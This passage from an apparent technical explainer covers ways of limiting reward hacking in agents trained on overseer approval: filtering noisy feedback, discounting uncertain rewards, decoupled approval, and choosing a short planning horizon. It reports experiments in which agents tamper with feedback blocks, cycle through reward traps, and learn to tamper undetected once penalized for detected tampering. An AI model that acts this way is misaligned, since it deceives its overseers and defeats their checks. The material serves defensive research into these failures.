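### Filtering noisy feedback

COACH averages out random mistakes only if there is enough feedback. If an overseer gives +1 or −1 and 40% of the scores have the wrong sign, a good action still averages +0.2. It takes about 65 independent judgements of that action for the majority to be right 95% of the time, or about 15 if the error rate is 30%.

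In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) try to find the wrong scores instead. They first train a classifier on a small set of correct feedback to predict whether the overseer would approve of an action. While the agent trains, the program ranks each new batch of scores by how much they differ from the classifier's predictions. It keeps those that differ least, reverses the sign of those that differ most, and uses both groups to update the agent and the classifier. The designer has to know the error rate to decide how many scores to keep.

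The researchers tested this in three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, finding a key to open a door, and landing a spacecraft. A program with an expert policy provided the feedback, and each score had the same chance of being reversed. Under a limited feedback budget, CANDERE-COACH outperformed Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH, in all three tasks at error rates of 30% and 40%. At 40%, CANDERE-COACH still did not reach the landing task's success threshold, and its results on the pole task were unstable.

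With unlimited feedback, Deep COACH also learned the pole task at a 40% error rate, but more slowly. Filtering is therefore most useful when feedback is limited. The classifier also has to keep learning, because the agent reaches situations that the first examples didn't cover. When the classifier started with 25 correct examples in the pole task at 30% noise, continued training raised the share of correct scores in the filtered data to about 95%. Without continued training, the share fell over time. The method still worked when 10% or 20% of the starting examples were wrong, but it deteriorated at 30%.

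Li and colleagues leave the study of errors that depend on a feature of the situation to future work, but their method could make such errors worse. If an overseer nearly always approves of tidy but useless work, a classifier that keeps learning from those scores may learn to predict approval for such work. A rare correct objection would then look like noise, and the program would reverse it.

### Trusting approval less where it is uncertain

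Other methods keep every score but lower those that look unreliable. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining several reward models are versions of one formula:

adjusted score = −β·ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each model's score and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the ordinary mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

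Suppose eight of ten models give an answer 1 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 0.8 and the minimum is 0. With β = 0.5, the full formula gives 0.59. With β = 0.1, it gives 0.16, but the Gaussian version gives −0.09, which is lower than any model's score. The Gaussian version can therefore be too cautious when a few models strongly disagree with the rest. Small groups of models also give poor estimates of the variance, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

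Lowering uncertain scores can reduce the horizon an agent needs. In the corridor, a cell overrated by 0.2 held the agent until M exceeded 20. If the models disagree about that cell, and the adjustment lowers its score by 0.15 more than its neighbours', M only has to exceed 5. But the adjustment doesn't correct mistakes that all the models share. Hahami and colleagues also stress that the uncertainty estimates have to be calibrated.

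*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) proves that a policy that takes variance into account is less likely to do worse than the one training started from. This benefit depends on the variance estimates. In simulations it was largest when some rewards were much more uncertain than others.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested a related method on agents that could exploit a faulty reward. Five value estimates and three simulated annotators supply two measures of disagreement, σ₁ and σ₂. The agent chooses the action with the highest

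μ / (1 + λ(α·σ₁ + β·σ₂)),

where μ is the average estimate of the action's value and the other symbols are weights. In the main test, the agent crossed a ten-by-ten grid to a goal worth 10, past three traps that paid 4 each time it entered. A standard deep RL agent entered traps about 43 times per episode, on roughly every other step, and earned an average reward of 166. Nearly all of that must have come from moving in and out of traps, which is a positive circuit.

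Singha's method reduced trap visits by 93.6%, to fewer than 3 per episode. The agent's average reward was 1.23. Singha presents this as the intended result of avoiding the traps, but the goal alone is worth 10, so the agent probably seldom reached it. Singha reports that in further tests with 10% to 30% noise in the annotations, the method's violations stayed close to zero while the other methods' rose steadily.

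The formula also makes actions with negative values look better when they are more uncertain. For example, an action worth −1 scores −0.5 if uncertainty doubles the denominator. Tasks with a penalty for every step often produce negative values. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, instead of dividing by it, avoids this problem.

### Judging one action while taking another

In all the schemes so far, the agent receives feedback on the action it has just taken. If that action interferes with the feedback, the agent can learn to interfere. Decoupled approval prevents some of this. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and receives the overseer's feedback on the other.

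Suppose useful work deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives next. An agent that learns from the action it takes gets 1 for work and 10 for tampering. Under decoupled approval, the overseer judges an action drawn separately from the one the agent takes. If the agent draws each action half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the score of whichever action the overseer judges. Work then averages 6 and tampering 5, so the agent learns to work. However, it needs more experience to detect the difference of 1, because the extra 10 appears in only half the scores.

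Uesato and colleagues prove that this works when tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the overseer might judge. They tested it in a simulated 3D room where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could raise its score by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
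| Ordinary RL on the blocks' readings | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL on true rewards that agents can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Shortening the horizon to one step gave most of the improvement. The one-step agents tampered when they came across a block while collecting apples, but they didn't go looking for one. If every opportunity to tamper lies far from the normal route, a short horizon may be enough. Decoupling removes the remaining incentive to tamper along the way, and it reduced tampering to the level of the agent trained on true rewards.

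Decoupled approval assumes that the overseer's judgement was accurate before anyone interfered with it, so it doesn't correct noise or bias. It can also fail when an action raises only its own score, for example by persuading the overseer that actions of that kind are good. Overseers may find it harder to judge an action that nobody carried out, but MONA benefits because they can't score that action by its results. The method is also designed for a one-step horizon. The agent never experiences what would have followed the judged action, so a designer can't simply increase M to compensate for a poor overseer.

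| Scheme | Error it tolerates | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | Faulty rewards beyond M, however large | Faulty rewards within M |
| Feedback as an advantage | Scores that change with the agent's progress | A consistent preference for a bad action |
| Filtering | Random reversals at a known rate | Mistakes that follow a pattern |
| Lowering uncertain scores | Errors that judges disagree about | Errors that judges share |
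| Decoupled approval | Tampering that shifts all scores equally | Inaccurate approval |

The designer can combine several of these schemes, but none of them corrects the error when overseers agree on a wrong answer. The designer has to fix that error in the approval itself or use a longer horizon over which real rewards outweigh it.

### A procedure for choosing M

1. Start with M = 1 and steps small enough for the overseer to judge. If the agent fails, repeat the run with approval known to be good, for instance in a simulator. If it fails again, the training is at fault and M should stay where it is.
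2. If good approval works and the overseer's doesn't, improve the overseer's approval. Average repeated judgements if the error is fresh, and look for bias if it isn't. Better approval reduces the horizon the agent needs without bringing more of the faulty reward within reach.
3. If the agent still fails, raise M one step at a time on tasks with trustworthy outcomes, such as mathematical problems with known answers or programs with thorough hidden tests. Stop at the first value that makes the agent competent, even if a larger one earns more reward.
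4. List the plausible hacks and count the steps in the shortest, starting from the closest point on the agent's normal route. Keep M below that number, with a margin.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. On the example board, the hack takes eleven moves from the start, but only nine once box A is one push from the hole, because the agent can then turn back, sink box B behind it and sink box A. The largest safe M is therefore 8, even with an exact count and no approval error. Completing the job takes five moves, so M = 5 or 6 would leave some margin, though very noisy approval could still use it up, as the earlier example with ε = 0.9 showed.

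If the agent isn't competent at any horizon below the limit, raising M past the limit only replaces one failure with another. The designer then has to correct the reward, find a better overseer or give the agent an easier task.

The two kinds of failure usually look different:

| | M is too short | M is too long |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Wanders, or stalls where approval is high | Takes purposeful detours that the task doesn't need |
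| Observed reward | Stays low | Keeps rising |
| True performance | Stays low | Levels off or falls |
| After a small increase in M | Often improves | Hacking becomes more frequent |

A low hacking rate may only mean that the agent can't do the job, as in Heath's pilot. Stalling can also mean this, but when approval counts at every step, an agent with a long horizon may instead stall because waiting brings it more approval. Returning to M = 1 helps to distinguish the two cases. If the stalling stops, the horizon was too long.

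The designer can tell that reward is rising while performance falls only by measuring true performance separately, with a measurement that isn't used to train the agent. In the apple-collecting experiment, the agent penalized for detected tampering learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest that developers could use a detector to decide whether to deploy the agent, instead of using it to penalize the agent during training. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria.

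The main difficulty is that the designer usually doesn't know the shortest hack. Designers can use tasks with trustworthy outcomes to find the minimum horizon the agent needs, but not the maximum that is safe, because the rewards in those tasks contain no flaw to exploit. Planting a known hack, as Farquhar and colleagues did with boxes that only partly blocked the camera, tests whether hacking begins at the expected horizon, but it doesn't reveal shorter hacks that nobody has thought of. Hacks can also get shorter during development, for example when developers give the agent a tool that does in one call what used to take six steps. The designer then has to count the steps again, and may have to lower M for an agent that had been behaving well.
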